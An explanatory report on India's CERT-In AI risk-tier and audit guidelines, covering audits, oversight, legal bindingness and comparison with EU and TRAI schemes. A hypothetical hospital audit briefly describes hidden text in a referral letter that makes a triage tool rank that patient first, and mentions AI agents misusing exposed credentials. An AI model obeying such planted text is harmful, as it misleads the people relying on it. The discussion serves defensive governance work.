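CIO&Leader's *AI Governance* describes an imaginary case in which a company's approval rates and risk scores shift without an outage or an alert. An engineer says the model updated itself. The staff cannot tell whether the cause is drift (a gradual change in how well a model fits the world), bias or something worse. They check the national AI governance guidelines, which Narayanan and colleagues date to November 2025, and CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule, but do not know whether they have anything to report. To find out,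 they might have to compare versions of the model and examine weeks of data, which few teams could do in six hours.

In its published answers on the 2022 Directions, CERT-In said that organisations could report whatever information they had within six hours and send the rest within a reasonable time. A company that finds an intruder in its systems can report the intrusion at once and explain later how the intruder got in. Fast reporting is valuable to other potential victims, since the criminals in CERT-In's October advisory did their damage within hours.

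An incomplete report is less help to the staff in CIO&Leader's example, because they don't know whether there was an incident. The 2013 definition covers suspected events, which favours reporting early, but almost any odd output could seem suspicious. If every company reported every unexplained change in a model, CERT-In would struggle to find the real attacks. A bank could reasonably set its own threshold in advance. It might investigate a small shift in approval rates internally, but report within six hours if the shift coincided with an edit to the model's instructions that nobody at the bank admitted to making.

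## What high-risk and critical systems must do in addition

Business Standard listed eight things that depend on a system's tier: the depth, frequency and independence of the audit, the extent of documentation, the level of human oversight, and the requirements for monitoring, reporting and assurance. Presumably all eight become stricter as the tier rises, but the press reports do not give the exact requirements for high-risk or critical systems in any of these areas. A hospital can infer from them that a high-risk triage tool needs a more thorough audit than an office tool would, but not how much more thorough.

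The difference between the two upper tiers is also unclear. Hindustan Times mentioned the requirements for high-risk and critical systems together, which could mean that both tiers have the same duties. Business Standard's list suggests instead that the requirements increase with each of the four tiers. At least one duty probably differs, since CERT-In would have little reason to create two identical tiers.

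Neither newspaper mentions auditing a system before it goes into use, testing it by deliberately trying to fool it, getting senior management's approval, or letting a person override or stop it. CERT-In may require some of these under the eight headings.

### How deep the audit goes

In a shallow audit of the triage tool, the auditor might read the hospital's policies and confirm that somebody had tested it. In a deeper audit, the auditor would feed patient records into the tool and check its rankings. The deepest audits would also examine the training data and code, which the hospital may not have.

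CERT-In listed technical testing among the requirements for effective assurance, so auditors probably have to test upper-tier systems themselves. They need many test cases to catch rare errors. Suppose a triage tool ranks one heart attack patient in 500 as non-urgent. An auditor who tests it on the records of 100 heart attack patients has an 82% chance of missing the error. With 1,500 records, the chance falls to about 5%. The larger test takes much more work, because a doctor may have to confirm the right answer for each record.

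CERT-In already requires deeper audits of some ordinary software. According to Mondaq's *What Do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 Mean*, auditors must use a checklist of 282 controls when they audit critical government applications that involve sensitive personal data. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva also links the checklist to critical applications with such data. A triage tool in a government hospital may well qualify. But CERT-In designed the checklist for general cyber and information security, so an auditor could complete it without learning whether the tool ranks patients correctly.

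### How often, and by whom

CERT-In already expects organisations to have a comprehensive audit at least once a year, so a stricter schedule for the upper tiers would have to require audits more often. For example, a faulty update could make the triage tool rank diabetic patients too low in a way that only an audit would reveal. If the update were equally likely to arrive on any day, the fault would last six months on average with yearly audits and three months with half-yearly ones. Half-yearly audits would also suit the 180-day rule on logs, because the logs would cover nearly the whole period since the last audit.

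Fixed dates still poorly suit systems that change often. If the hospital updates its tool every month, a half-yearly audit covers one version in six. A sensible arrangement would be a full audit on a fixed schedule and a short set of standard tests after each update.

Audits also vary in how independent they are. The hospital's IT staff could audit the tool they look after, or the hospital could use a separate internal audit department or an outside firm. Even an outside firm may be lenient if it hopes to sell the client other services. CERT-In's statement calls for third-party assurance, which suggests outside auditors for at least the upper tiers. It is less clear whether outside auditors must be empanelled and whether internal staff may audit low-risk systems.

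The conflict-of-interest rule could also vary by tier. For a critical system, CERT-In could reasonably bar a firm from auditing safeguards it installed, rather than only requiring it to disclose and manage the conflict.

Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives people who rely on a system but cannot inspect it themselves, such as patients. Financial auditors offer two main levels. For limited assurance, they do modest checks and report whether they came across anything wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test enough to state that the accounts are sound. CERT-In could apply limited assurance to the lower AI risk tiers and reasonable assurance to the upper ones, though the press reports don't indicate that it has.

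### Documentation and human control

Organisations must keep settings and changes traceable in every tier, so the extra documentation in the upper tiers probably covers the reasons for them. Suppose the triage tool moves patients to the front of the queue if it estimates at least a 5% chance of a heart attack. A threshold of 2% would catch more heart attacks but also produce more false alarms, which would delay other patients. Under the traceability rule, an auditor can find out that the threshold was 5% and when it was set. The auditor of a high-risk system should also be able to find out who chose 5%, what evidence they had and which alternatives they rejected.

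Senior managers might also have to approve putting a high-risk system into use, though the press reports mention no such requirement. The nearest existing rule is in the 2025 audit guidelines, which require the head of an organisation to authorise any decision to leave a weakness unrepaired.

For the triage tool, a higher level of human oversight could mean that a nurse confirms each ranking before it takes effect, or that rankings take effect at once but nurses can move patients up. It could also mean that a doctor reviews a sample of past rankings each week. The weekly review would reveal patterns that a nurse who sees one patient at a time would miss, but it would come too late for patients the tool had already ranked wrongly.

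CERT-In could not sensibly require human approval of every decision in the critical tier, because some systems, such as power-grid controllers, have to act within seconds, before an engineer could even read a proposed action. People have to control such systems in advance, by setting limits they cannot exceed, and afterwards, by switching them to manual operation.

Being able to stop the system is only useful if the organisation can manage without it. Nurses who have relied on the triage tool for three years may be slow at ranking patients by hand, and new nurses may never have done it. If the hospital can't switch the tool off safely on a busy night, its staff will hesitate to do so. An auditor could check whether the hospital can manage by asking it to run one shift without the tool.

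### Monitoring and reporting

CERT-In's statement calls for continuous monitoring of AI in general, so the upper tiers presumably need more of it or a faster response to what it finds. Ordinary security monitoring detects intruders, for example by flagging unusual logins, but a triage tool's output also needs monitoring. If the tool normally ranks 12% of patients as urgent, a hospital that sees 400 patients a day should expect about 48 urgent cases. If patients fall ill independently, a day with only 28 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand days. The hospital should then check whether somebody has changed the tool.

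Monitoring also needs people who can respond quickly. If the security team doesn't read a 2 am alert until 9 am, the tool may have ranked a hundred patients in the meantime. In the cases that AI companies disclosed to CERT-In before its October advisory, the agents used passwords and other credentials that organisations had left exposed. An intruder with a valid password can look like an ordinary user, so a hospital would have to monitor what each account does as well as who logs in.

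How reporting could vary by tier is less clear, since the six-hour deadline already applies to all AI-related security incidents. The press coverage does not mention a shorter deadline for critical systems. CERT-In could ask for more detail about incidents in the upper tiers, or for reports of near misses, such as a successful attack on a test copy of the triage tool. It could also require regular reports to the organisation's board.

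### A hospital triage tool through one audit cycle

A hypothetical private hospital buys its triage tool from a startup with 12 employees, which built it on a language model rented from a large AI company. The hospital has placed the tool in the high tier. The steps below follow the order in the 2025 audit guidelines, which the hospital would probably use because the November guidelines have no reported audit procedure of their own.

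The hospital first sets the scope of the audit. According to Mondaq, the inventory under the 2025 guidelines should cover development, test and live systems, as well as anything that suppliers run, so the startup's servers and the rented model belong in it. It is unclear whether the hospital must finish the audit before it first uses the tool on patients.

The hospital can list the rented model more easily than it can get an auditor access to it. According to Narayanan and colleagues, organisations are expected to do due diligence on third-party datasets and pre-trained models, which the hospital could do partly by questioning its suppliers. CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements*, which are for technology suppliers, also cover human oversight and logging, so the startup may already have some of the evidence. But no reported provision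 of the November guidelines requires the AI company to give the hospital's auditor access to its model.

Next, the hospital chooses an auditor, who should ideally ask an emergency doctor whether the rankings are medically sound. The required qualifications and degree of independence are unknown.

The auditor tests the tool on 1,500 old patient records and finds two problems. A line of hidden text in a referral letter can make the tool put that patient first. The tool also ranks women with heart attacks lower than men who are equally ill, because the startup trained it mostly on men's records. It is not settled how many tests a high-risk system needs or how large a difference between men and women counts as a failure.

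The auditor has to tell the hospital immediately about any weakness of high or critical severity. The hidden-text flaw is a security weakness, so the auditor can at least try to score it. The bias against women may be more dangerous, but the scoring systems CERT-In prescribed in 2025 are for security flaws and have no obvious way to rate bias, so the auditor would have to decide alone how urgent it was.

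The startup fixes the hidden-text flaw in a week, but needs four months to collect more women's records and retrain the tool. The hospital could stop using the tool in the meantime, or keep it and have nurses rank all women with chest pain by hand. It could also change nothing if its head formally accepted the risk, though the press reports do not show whether CERT-In has restricted this option for high-risk AI.

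The auditor then returns to verify the repairs. It should repeat all the original tests, because retraining can improve the rankings of women and worsen those of another group. It is unclear whether CERT-In requires this. After the final report, the hospital keeps logs, monitors the tool and reports incidents until the next audit. The date of that audit is also unclear, although it should be within a year.

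### If the tool were critical

If its tool were critical, the hospital would probably follow the same steps in the same order. Some steps would be stricter, but the reports do not identify which. For example, it might need a half-yearly audit, an auditor with no other business at the hospital, or a doctor on call to take over from the tool.

Business Standard's eight headings don't include a time limit for repairs, which matters most to patients in this example. As far as the reports show, the hospital could take four months to fix the bias in either tier. A deeper audit would be more likely to find the problem, and better oversight might limit the damage, but women with heart attacks could still wait too long while the startup retrained the tool. CERT-In could address this by barring critical systems from making or influencing decisions about any group for whom they are known to be unsafe.

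### Small firms and startups

According to Hindustan Times, CERT-In stressed that small companies and startups with systems in the upper tiers must meet the same standards as everyone else. So the 12-person startup gets no concession if it uses a high-risk system itself, and neither does a five-doctor clinic that buys the triage tool.

CERT-In has been more lenient with small firms on general cybersecurity. Its *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises (MSMEs)* (2025) sets out 15 basic controls, such as backups, strong passwords and regular software updates, divided into 45 recommendations. Small firms may assess themselves against these and "may" hire an empanelled auditor for a baseline audit at least once a year. The document does not mention AI.

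| | 15 basic controls (2025) | AI audit guidelines (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who they cover | Micro, small and medium enterprises | Organisations of any size |
| What they cover | General cybersecurity | AI systems |
| Effect of risk | One list for all, plus extra measures a firm chooses after assessing its own risks | Four tiers, with stricter requirements in the upper two |
| Audit | Optional baseline audit, at least yearly | Audit across nine domains, with depth and frequency set by the tier |
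| Incident reports | Within six hours | Within six hours |
| Logs | At least 180 days, stored in India | 180 days |

The basic controls are stricter than they first appear. One recommendation is to have an independent third party assess business-critical systems for weaknesses at least once a year, even though the baseline audit is optional. Another is to follow CERT-In's guidelines, which would now include those on AI. A startup therefore can't treat completing all 45 recommendations as a substitute for an AI audit. CERT-In calls the list a minimum and tells small firms to go beyond it.

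The main argument for an exemption is that audits have large fixed costs. An auditor needs about as long to understand and test a triage tool used in two hospitals as one used in 200. If the audit costs 1.5 million rupees and the tool's maker ends up paying, that is 7.5% of yearly revenue for a startup that earns 20 million rupees and 0.0075% for a company that earns 20 billion. The startup would also lose a larger share of its engineers' time, since two people answering the auditor's questions are a sixth of its staff. The Mainstream's *India's CERT-In Launches Critical Cybersecurity Guidelines for MSMEs* (2025) noted that small Indian firms often have limited budgets and few resources for cybersecurity.

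These costs could also harm patients. If startups avoid medical AI because they cannot afford the audits, hospitals will have fewer tools to choose from and might miss out on the best one. Other startups may understate their tool's risk to keep it out of the upper tiers, and it would then get less scrutiny than if CERT-In had offered a cheaper audit.

The case for treating small and large companies alike is that the harm depends on the system and how people use it. If the tool misses a man's heart attack, he is harmed just as much when a small company made it. Small firms may also need the audit more, since a team of 12 is unlikely to include a security specialist. A large company could also easily exploit an exemption for small firms by placing its riskiest product in a small subsidiary.

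India's data protection law similarly places heavier duties on some organisations because of the personal data they handle. Narayanan and colleagues write that the government chooses these "significant data fiduciaries" according to actual risk, not just size. A small company with very sensitive data can therefore have the same duties as a large one.

The case for uniform treatment is stronger, mainly because the tiers already partly account for size through the scale of a system's data. If a startup's tool is high risk despite having few users, the danger must come from something else, such as the severity of the harm, and easing its requirements because the company is small would count size twice.

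Cost is still a problem, but CERT-In could reduce it without lowering the standard. If 30 hospitals buy the same triage tool, one thorough audit of the shared parts could serve all of them. If that audit cost 1.5 million rupees, each hospital's share would be 50,000 rupees. Each hospital would then need only a smaller audit of its own settings, staff and data. CERT-In would have to let hospitals rely on an audit they did not commission, and it is unclear from the press reports whether it does.

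## Whether the guidelines are binding

An organisation that ignores the risk tiers probably breaks no law. Hindustan Times reported on 5 November that CERT-In had not stated in the document which legal provision it was using, when the guidelines apply, or what happens to organisations that do not follow them. CERT-In does not appear to have clarified any of this since.

The missing legal provision matters most, because CERT-In could have used more than one power, and disobedience is punishable under only some of them. The missing date is also a practical problem, because a bank that has used the same loan model since 2024 cannot tell whether it should already have assigned the model a tier or still has a year to do so.

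### CERT-In's powers under section 70B

Section 70B(4)(e) of the Information Technology Act makes it CERT-In's function to issue guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers on information security. Section 70B(6) lets it call for information from, and give directions to, service providers, data centres, companies, intermediaries (businesses that carry or host other people's data) and "any other person".

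Section 70B(7) makes it an offence to withhold that information or disobey a direction, but it does not mention guidelines. The old wording, in Indian Kanoon's *Section 70B(7) in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, set the maximum punishment at one year in prison, a fine of one lakh (100,000) rupees, or both.

The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023 reduced or removed criminal penalties in many Indian laws. It raised the maximum fine under section 70B a hundredfold, to one crore (10 million) rupees. The change took effect on 30 November 2023, according to Trilegal's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023* (2023).

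Lawyers have described the prison term differently. JSA (2023) expected the bill to decriminalise the offence and leave only a monetary penalty. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Jan Vishwas Act Amends Provisions Of The IT Act* (2024), written after the bill became law, mentions only the larger sum. The extract published by CSIR (2023), a government research council, shows that the Act replaced a possible prison term with a penalty in section 33 but only raised an amount in section 44. In section 70B it very probably changed only the amount, so a person who disobeys a direction can still go to prison.

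A court can take up a case under this section only if an officer authorised by CERT-In files a complaint, so a company's rivals and customers cannot prosecute it themselves.

### How CERT-In stated its authority in 2022 and 2025

CERT-In issued the 2022 Directions on 28 April under section 70B(6), as JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) notes. They took effect after 60 days, and the government then gave small firms until 25 September to comply. Organisations knew which power CERT-In was using, when they had to comply and what the penalty was. CERT-In's website also lists its section 70B directions separately from its guidelines.

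It is harder to say whether the 2025 audit guidelines are binding. CERT-In opened them by setting out its powers to issue guidelines and give directions, and the punishment for disobedience. It also cited rule 9 of its 2013 rules, which includes security audits among its activities. It then declared the guidelines "binding" on empanelled auditors and on "auditee entities covered under the relevant provisions".

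The declaration is effective against auditors, who accept CERT-In's conditions when they join its list and can be removed from it. Its effect on auditees is less clear. CERT-In did not explain which provisions cover which organisations, and elsewhere it described the guidelines as intended for those that "are required to or are seeking to" assess their security. A company that is not legally required to have an audit and doesn't want one could argue that the guidelines do not apply to it. It could also argue that section 70B(7) punishes disobedience to directions, and that CERT-In cannot extend that offence to guidelines by calling them binding.

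Still, in the 2025 document CERT-In at least told auditees that it regarded compliance as an obligation. The November 2026 guidelines contain no such statement, and the omission is more significant because the agency evidently knew how to make one.

### The argument that the guidelines bind

The simplest argument for treating the guidelines as law is that CERT-In has statutory powers over organisations in India and wrote them in mandatory terms.

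CERT-In has the power to give directions, but it can also publish guidance, so that power does not by itself make these guidelines a direction. JSA traced CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint to both section 70B(4)(e) and section 70B(6), and still concluded that it was guidance.

The reported wording is inconsistent. According to Business Standard, organisations "must" classify their AI systems, report incidents, keep logs and make changes traceable, but they "should" conduct audits across the nine domains. If CERT-In chose these verbs, the scheme is odd, because a hospital would have to label its triage tool critical but could skip the audit that the label is supposed to govern. The verbs may be the newspaper's, though, since they appear in its paraphrase and not in a quotation.

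Hindustan Times reports that small firms get no exemption in the upper tiers, which also makes the guidelines sound mandatory. But CERT-In can make a recommendation to firms of every size, so the lack of an exemption does not settle whether compliance is compulsory.

Even if the guidelines used "must" throughout, that alone would not create a legal duty. Voluntary technical standards also use such language, but they bind only those who adopt them or are required by law to do so. For example, CERT-In's June 2026 document for technology vendors has "Requirements" in its title, and Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, described its contents to parliament as requirements for vendors. Yet in the text, CERT-In (2026) calls them "guidelines / recommendations".

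A better argument that the November guidelines are binding is that they are a direction in substance, whatever CERT-In called them. India's Supreme Court has held that an official act is not invalid merely because the authority failed to name the power behind it, as long as the power exists. CERT-In has the power to direct companies to classify their AI systems. If the guidelines told companies that they must do so, CERT-In arguably used that power without naming it.

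This is a serious argument, but it probably fails. The court's rule protects acts that would otherwise have no legal basis, and these guidelines already have one in section 70B(4)(e), which lets CERT-In issue guidelines. Courts also tend to read criminal provisions narrowly, so it seems very unlikely that a judge would punish a hospital for missing a duty with no set date in a document that CERT-In had never called a direction.

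### The argument that they are only guidance

Lawyers' comments on the May blueprint support the opposite reading, that the guidelines are not binding. Khaitan & Co wrote that the blueprint was not a binding document and that no statutory rule-making provision backed it. JSA called it guidance "rather than binding regulation". Neither firm was writing about the November guidelines, so this is an argument by analogy.

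The analogy between the blueprint and the November guidelines is fairly good, because the same agency issued both within six months and both deal with how organisations should govern AI. The main difference is tone. In JSA's summary, the blueprint consists of recommendations, and its shortest repair deadline applies only "where feasible". The November guidelines reportedly contain firm commands, but firmer wording does not make up for the lack of a legal basis.

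Both firms thought their clients should pay attention to the blueprint. Khaitan & Co called it an indicator of "evolving regulatory expectations" and said the government might later turn the blueprint's repair deadlines into regulation. JSA described the blueprint as a detailed operational benchmark.

CERT-In could quickly give the tiers legal force by issuing a one-page direction under section 70B(6) that required organisations to follow the guidelines from a certain date. Any organisation that then failed to assign a tier would risk the fine. CERT-In could also direct a single power company to classify its grid controller.

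CERT-In's power to call for information is useful even without such a direction. If CERT-In asked a bank for a list of its AI systems and their tiers, the bank would commit an offence by refusing to answer. It would probably not commit one by answering truthfully that it had never assigned any tiers, though few banks would want to admit this.

According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), an official said in August that the ministry might bring in a proposed rule obliging intermediaries to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action. The ministry would hardly need this rule if its guidelines already bound intermediaries. The rule would do little to make the tiers binding, because most hospitals and manufacturers are not intermediaries in their ordinary work, and it is unclear whether the rule would cover documents from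 CERT-In as well as from the ministry.

### Duties that bind anyway

Some duties in the guidelines are compulsory because other laws impose them. The table separates these from duties that appear to rest on the guidelines alone. The entries on data protection and protected systems draw on Narayanan and colleagues.

| Duty | Legal source other than the guidelines | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Report cyber incidents within six hours | 2022 Directions | Organisations in general |
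| Keep logs for 180 days and synchronise clocks | 2022 Directions | Organisations in general |
| Protect personal data used by an AI system | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, in full effect by May 2027 | Organisations that process digital personal data |
| Have an empanelled auditor conduct security audits | 2018 rules on protected systems | Operators of computer systems that the government has designated as protected |
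| Assign each AI system a tier | None found in general law | – |
| Audit AI systems across all nine domains | None found in general law | – |
| Make training data, prompts and settings traceable | None found in general law | – |
| Meet stricter requirements in the upper tiers | None found in general law | – |

Under this division, a company that tries to follow the November guidelines can, strangely, fare worse than one that does not. Suppose two companies' meeting-notes assistants leak confidential minutes to an intruder. The first company has never heard of the tiers but reports the leak after five hours, so it has probably committed no offence. The second assigned the correct tier and audited all nine domains, but reported the leak two days late. It has disobeyed the 2022 Directions and could be fined up to one crore rupees.

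The six-hour reporting deadline may be only partly binding. If the guidelines define an AI security incident more broadly than the list in the 2022 Directions, companies are legally required to report only the incidents on that list. For other incidents, the deadline has no more legal force than the risk tiers.

The penalties for failing to protect personal data are much larger than CERT-In's. Narayanan and colleagues put the maximum at 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, 250 times the maximum fine under section 70B. A hospital therefore has good reason to secure a triage tool that could leak patient records, whatever the tool's tier.

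The rules for protected systems are the closest existing equivalent to a compulsory critical tier. The government can designate a computer system as protected if its failure would severely damage national security, the economy, public health or public order. If it has designated a power company's grid controls, the company is already required to have empanelled auditors examine them. A company does not bring its system under these rules by placing it in CERT-In's critical tier, because the government decides which systems are protected.

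### How guidance takes effect without a penalty

Organisations may have to use the tiers because a body other than CERT-In requires it. Sector regulators can do this most directly. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, issued a binding cybersecurity framework in August 2024. According to Narayanan and colleagues, it requires brokers, fund managers and others to adapt their security tests from a list of sources. The list includes a publication from the US standards institute NIST and the OWASP Testing Guide, a volunteer project's manual for testing websites. Neither is law in India, but SEBI's rules refer to both. SEBI could include CERT-In's AI guidelines by adding a sentence, and could then hold brokers accountable for not assigning tiers.

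Legislation can also refer to voluntary standards when it requires reasonable care. India's 2011 rules on sensitive personal data require "reasonable security practices" and recommend ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, as one way to comply. A company accused of carelessness can point to its compliance with that standard. The November guidelines could be used the same way for AI, although nothing in the press reports indicates that a regulator or court has done so.

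Public buyers can favour suppliers that follow guidance. Under the 2018 rules, operators of protected systems, including some government bodies, are to prioritise validated and certified security products where feasible. India does not require certification for technology products in general, but suppliers that want to sell to these operators have a reason to get it. A state health department could prefer triage tools whose makers had completed an AI audit. Unlike a fine, this preference would affect only companies that wanted the department's business.

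Contracts can extend such demands to suppliers that no regulator supervises. In an April 2024 guidance note on operational resilience, the Reserve Bank of India advised banks to make service providers contractually liable for how their subcontractors manage risk. A bank that rents a loan model could add a clause requiring the provider to classify the model, pass an audit and give the auditor access. If the provider refused, the bank could sue or end the contract without showing that CERT-In's guidelines are legally binding. This works better for a large bank than for a five-doctor clinic, which has little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

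Auditors are probably the quickest route to making the guidelines binding in practice, because CERT-In controls who is on its list of auditors. It has used guidance this way before. According to a circular from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS, 2024), internal and outside auditors are to use a set of security guidelines for government bodies, apparently CERT-In's own, as a baseline for judging an organisation's security. An auditor who used the AI guidelines the same way would ask a hospital for its triage tool's tier and record a finding if the tool had none.

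The hospital's head would then have to get the gap fixed or formally accept it, and insurers or business partners who asked for the audit report would notice the gap. The hospital might assign a tier just to avoid explaining why it hadn't.

However, auditors can only influence organisations that they audit. A startup with no regulator, no public customers and no auditor could ignore the tiers for years, even if its product belonged in the critical tier.

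## How the tiers differ from other AI risk classifications

An Indian organisation may have to classify the same AI system under more than one scheme. A software company in Pune that sells a loan model to a bank in Lisbon is subject to both the European Union's AI Act and CERT-In's guidelines. Telecom operators may soon have a classification from their own regulator as well. Most of these schemes have a "high-risk" class, but a system can be high-risk under one scheme and not under another.

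### The EU's classes and dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies outside Europe if they sell AI systems in the EU or if someone there uses what their systems produce. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. A system's level depends mainly on what it is for.

The Act's top tier consists of nine banned practices. They include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, building facial recognition databases from images scraped off the internet, and social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result. The newest ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts this as two bans, presumably one for each kind of material.

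The next level is high-risk, which a system can reach in two ways. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, calls the first the product safety route. It covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as surgical robots. The second covers uses on a list attached to the Act. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and names particular uses in each, such as marking exams or sorting job applicants' CVs.

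The next level down covers systems with transparency duties. A company must tell people they are dealing with an AI system if this isn't obvious, and makers of image generators must mark the output as artificial. These duties can apply to a high-risk system too, so the EU's levels overlap, whereas each system has only one CERT-In tier.

The Act sets almost no requirements for anything else, including most office software. CERT-In, by contrast, wants organisations to audit even their low-risk systems across all nine domains.

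The company that develops a system classifies it. National authorities can overrule the company, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on what the model can do. If the meeting-notes assistant and the hospital triage tool run on the same language model, only the triage tool is high-risk, and the model's developer has its own duties.

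In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for high-risk AI in products by a year. The transparency duties still began in August 2026, as the law firm summary Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses. These are the dates as they stand in December 2026:

| Date | What starts to apply |
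|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | The newest ban, and the duty to mark artificial content for generators already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

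One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the Act. European Parliament Research notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Indian auditors may have a similar problem if CERT-In's guidelines do not include criteria for judging each domain.

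### What "high-risk" means in each scheme

In the EU, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on whether its use is on a list. CERT-In's guidelines instead require someone to judge the severity of harm, the system's autonomy, its data and whether the effects are reversible.

The two tests often give similar results for obviously dangerous systems. The EU's list includes emergency patient triage, credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply, the last of which would probably cover the power-grid controller. The EU puts all three systems in the same class, but CERT-In's scheme could put the loan model in the high tier and the other two in the critical tier.

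The tests are more likely to give different results in less obvious cases. Suppose a small college uses AI to mark the exams of 40 students, and a teacher checks every mark. The system is high-risk in the EU because marking exams is a listed use. On CERT-In's factors, it might be low or moderate risk because few students are affected, a person makes the decision and the college can correct a wrong mark.

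An AI agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers without approval is not high-risk under the EU's rules, because paying invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. But CERT-In's factors could easily put it in one of the upper tiers, because it acts alone, it can read the company's bank details, and the company may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

The critical tier also differs from the EU's top level, which covers banned uses of AI. Neither Business Standard nor Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In bans any system, so a company can apparently use a critical system if it meets the stricter requirements.

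If the notes assistant also guessed from employees' voices who was bored or angry and told their manager, the EU would ban that feature unless it served a medical or safety purpose. Under CERT-In's scheme, the assistant might stay in the low or moderate tier, because it only informs a manager and harms nobody physically. An auditor could criticise the feature when checking bias or privacy, but no reported provision would make the company remove it. By contrast, the grid controller is in CERT-In's critical tier, but a power company may use it in the EU if the company follows the rules for high-risk systems.

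### The loan model under both schemes

The loan model is high-risk in the EU because it assesses whether individuals are creditworthy, which is a listed use. The number of customers makes no difference. The Act exempts listed systems that only do minor work, such as organizing application forms, but not those that profile people, as a credit model does. The bank therefore can't change the model's class by having a loan officer confirm its decisions.

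CERT-In's scheme would probably also rate the model high risk, but having an officer who really checked the applications could lower its autonomy score and perhaps its tier.

A small change in how a model is used can make its EU and CERT-In classifications differ. The EU's entry covers only the creditworthiness of individuals, so a model that decides on loans to companies is not on the list, however large the loans. The entry also excludes models that detect fraud. Under CERT-In's factors, both models could still be high risk, especially if the fraud model freezes customers' accounts without human approval.

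Even where the class is the same, the duties are not. The table compares them for a model that decides on loans to individuals.

| | EU AI Act | CERT-In's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main check | The developer assesses its own model before selling it | An audit, with depth, frequency and independence set by the tier |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents, within 15 days at most | Security incidents, within six hours |
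| Logs | At least six months as a rule | 180 days |
| Rejected applicants | The bank must tell them that it used AI, and they can ask for an explanation | No reported right |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 | None reported |

The EU does not require an outside body to check a credit model before sale, so a bank in Lisbon that buys one from a company in Pune may be relying on tests that only the company has done. CERT-In is stricter in this respect because it emphasizes independent audits. But the EU requires an assessment before the model is used, while CERT-In is not reported to require an audit before use.

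The two schemes also cover different incidents. Serious incidents under the AI Act include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination law. If the model rejects people because of their ethnicity, the developer would have to report this in the EU, but probably not to CERT-In. If a thief copies the model's files and harms no one, the developer must report the theft to CERT-In. The AI Act would probably not require a report, though other EU laws might.

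Another difference is how the rules apply to systems already in use. If the Lisbon bank is already using the model when the high-risk rules take effect, those rules will apply to the model only after a significant change to its design. No similar exception appears in the reports on CERT-In's guidelines.

A company that has to follow both the European and CERT-In schemes can reuse much of its evidence, including logs, test results and training data records. It should not reuse its European risk label, because a label such as "high-risk" does not show how the model scores on CERT-In's factors.

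### The national guidelines and the Reserve Bank

India's general AI policy, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), names kinds of risk, such as malicious use, bias and loss of control, but does not sort systems into tiers. A committee that CERT-In's parent ministry set up in July 2025 drafted it, according to PIB, the government's press bureau. The guidelines recommend that India develop its own risk assessment framework, based on evidence of actual harm.

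A bank therefore cannot look up its loan model's risk class in the national guidelines, and none of its duties depends on such a class. CERT-In's tiers could be a step towards the recommended framework, but the agency did not describe them that way in its quoted statement. The tiers are also narrower, since they determine how organisations audit their systems and have no reported effect on which systems organisations may build.

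The Reserve Bank of India's 2026 advisory on AI-related cyber threats does not appear to classify AI systems either. It covers threats to banks, not how risky a bank's own loan model is.

### The telecom regulator's draft

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft AI guidelines on 30 October 2026, five days before CERT-In published its guidelines. IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) reports that TRAI wants to apply the national guidelines consistently across the telecom sector. Unlike the national guidelines, TRAI's draft has risk classes.

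Operators would classify every AI system they use as high, medium or low risk. They would consider the system's importance to networks and services, its financial and operational effects, and its possible effects on consumers, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a system that manages network traffic, which could be high risk because a mistake might cut off mobile service in an area. A chatbot that answers routine questions could be lower risk.

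The draft is clearer than the reports on CERT-In's guidelines about who classifies a system. Each operator would still classify its own systems, but it would do so under a board-approved policy and review that policy at least once every financial year.

The consequences of a system's class are less clear. According to press coverage, operators would have to assess systems in all three classes before introducing or modifying them, and a designated officer would have to approve every system before use. High-risk systems might need closer supervision, but the coverage does not list any duties that apply only to them.

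TRAI also proposes a separate scale for incidents, with the same four labels as CERT-In's tiers: critical, high, moderate and low. A telecom company could therefore have a "critical" incident in a system that CERT-In's scheme rates as low risk. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* notes that TRAI has not yet defined the levels or set reporting deadlines. Operators would report only critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI, whereas CERT-In wants reports of every AI security incident.

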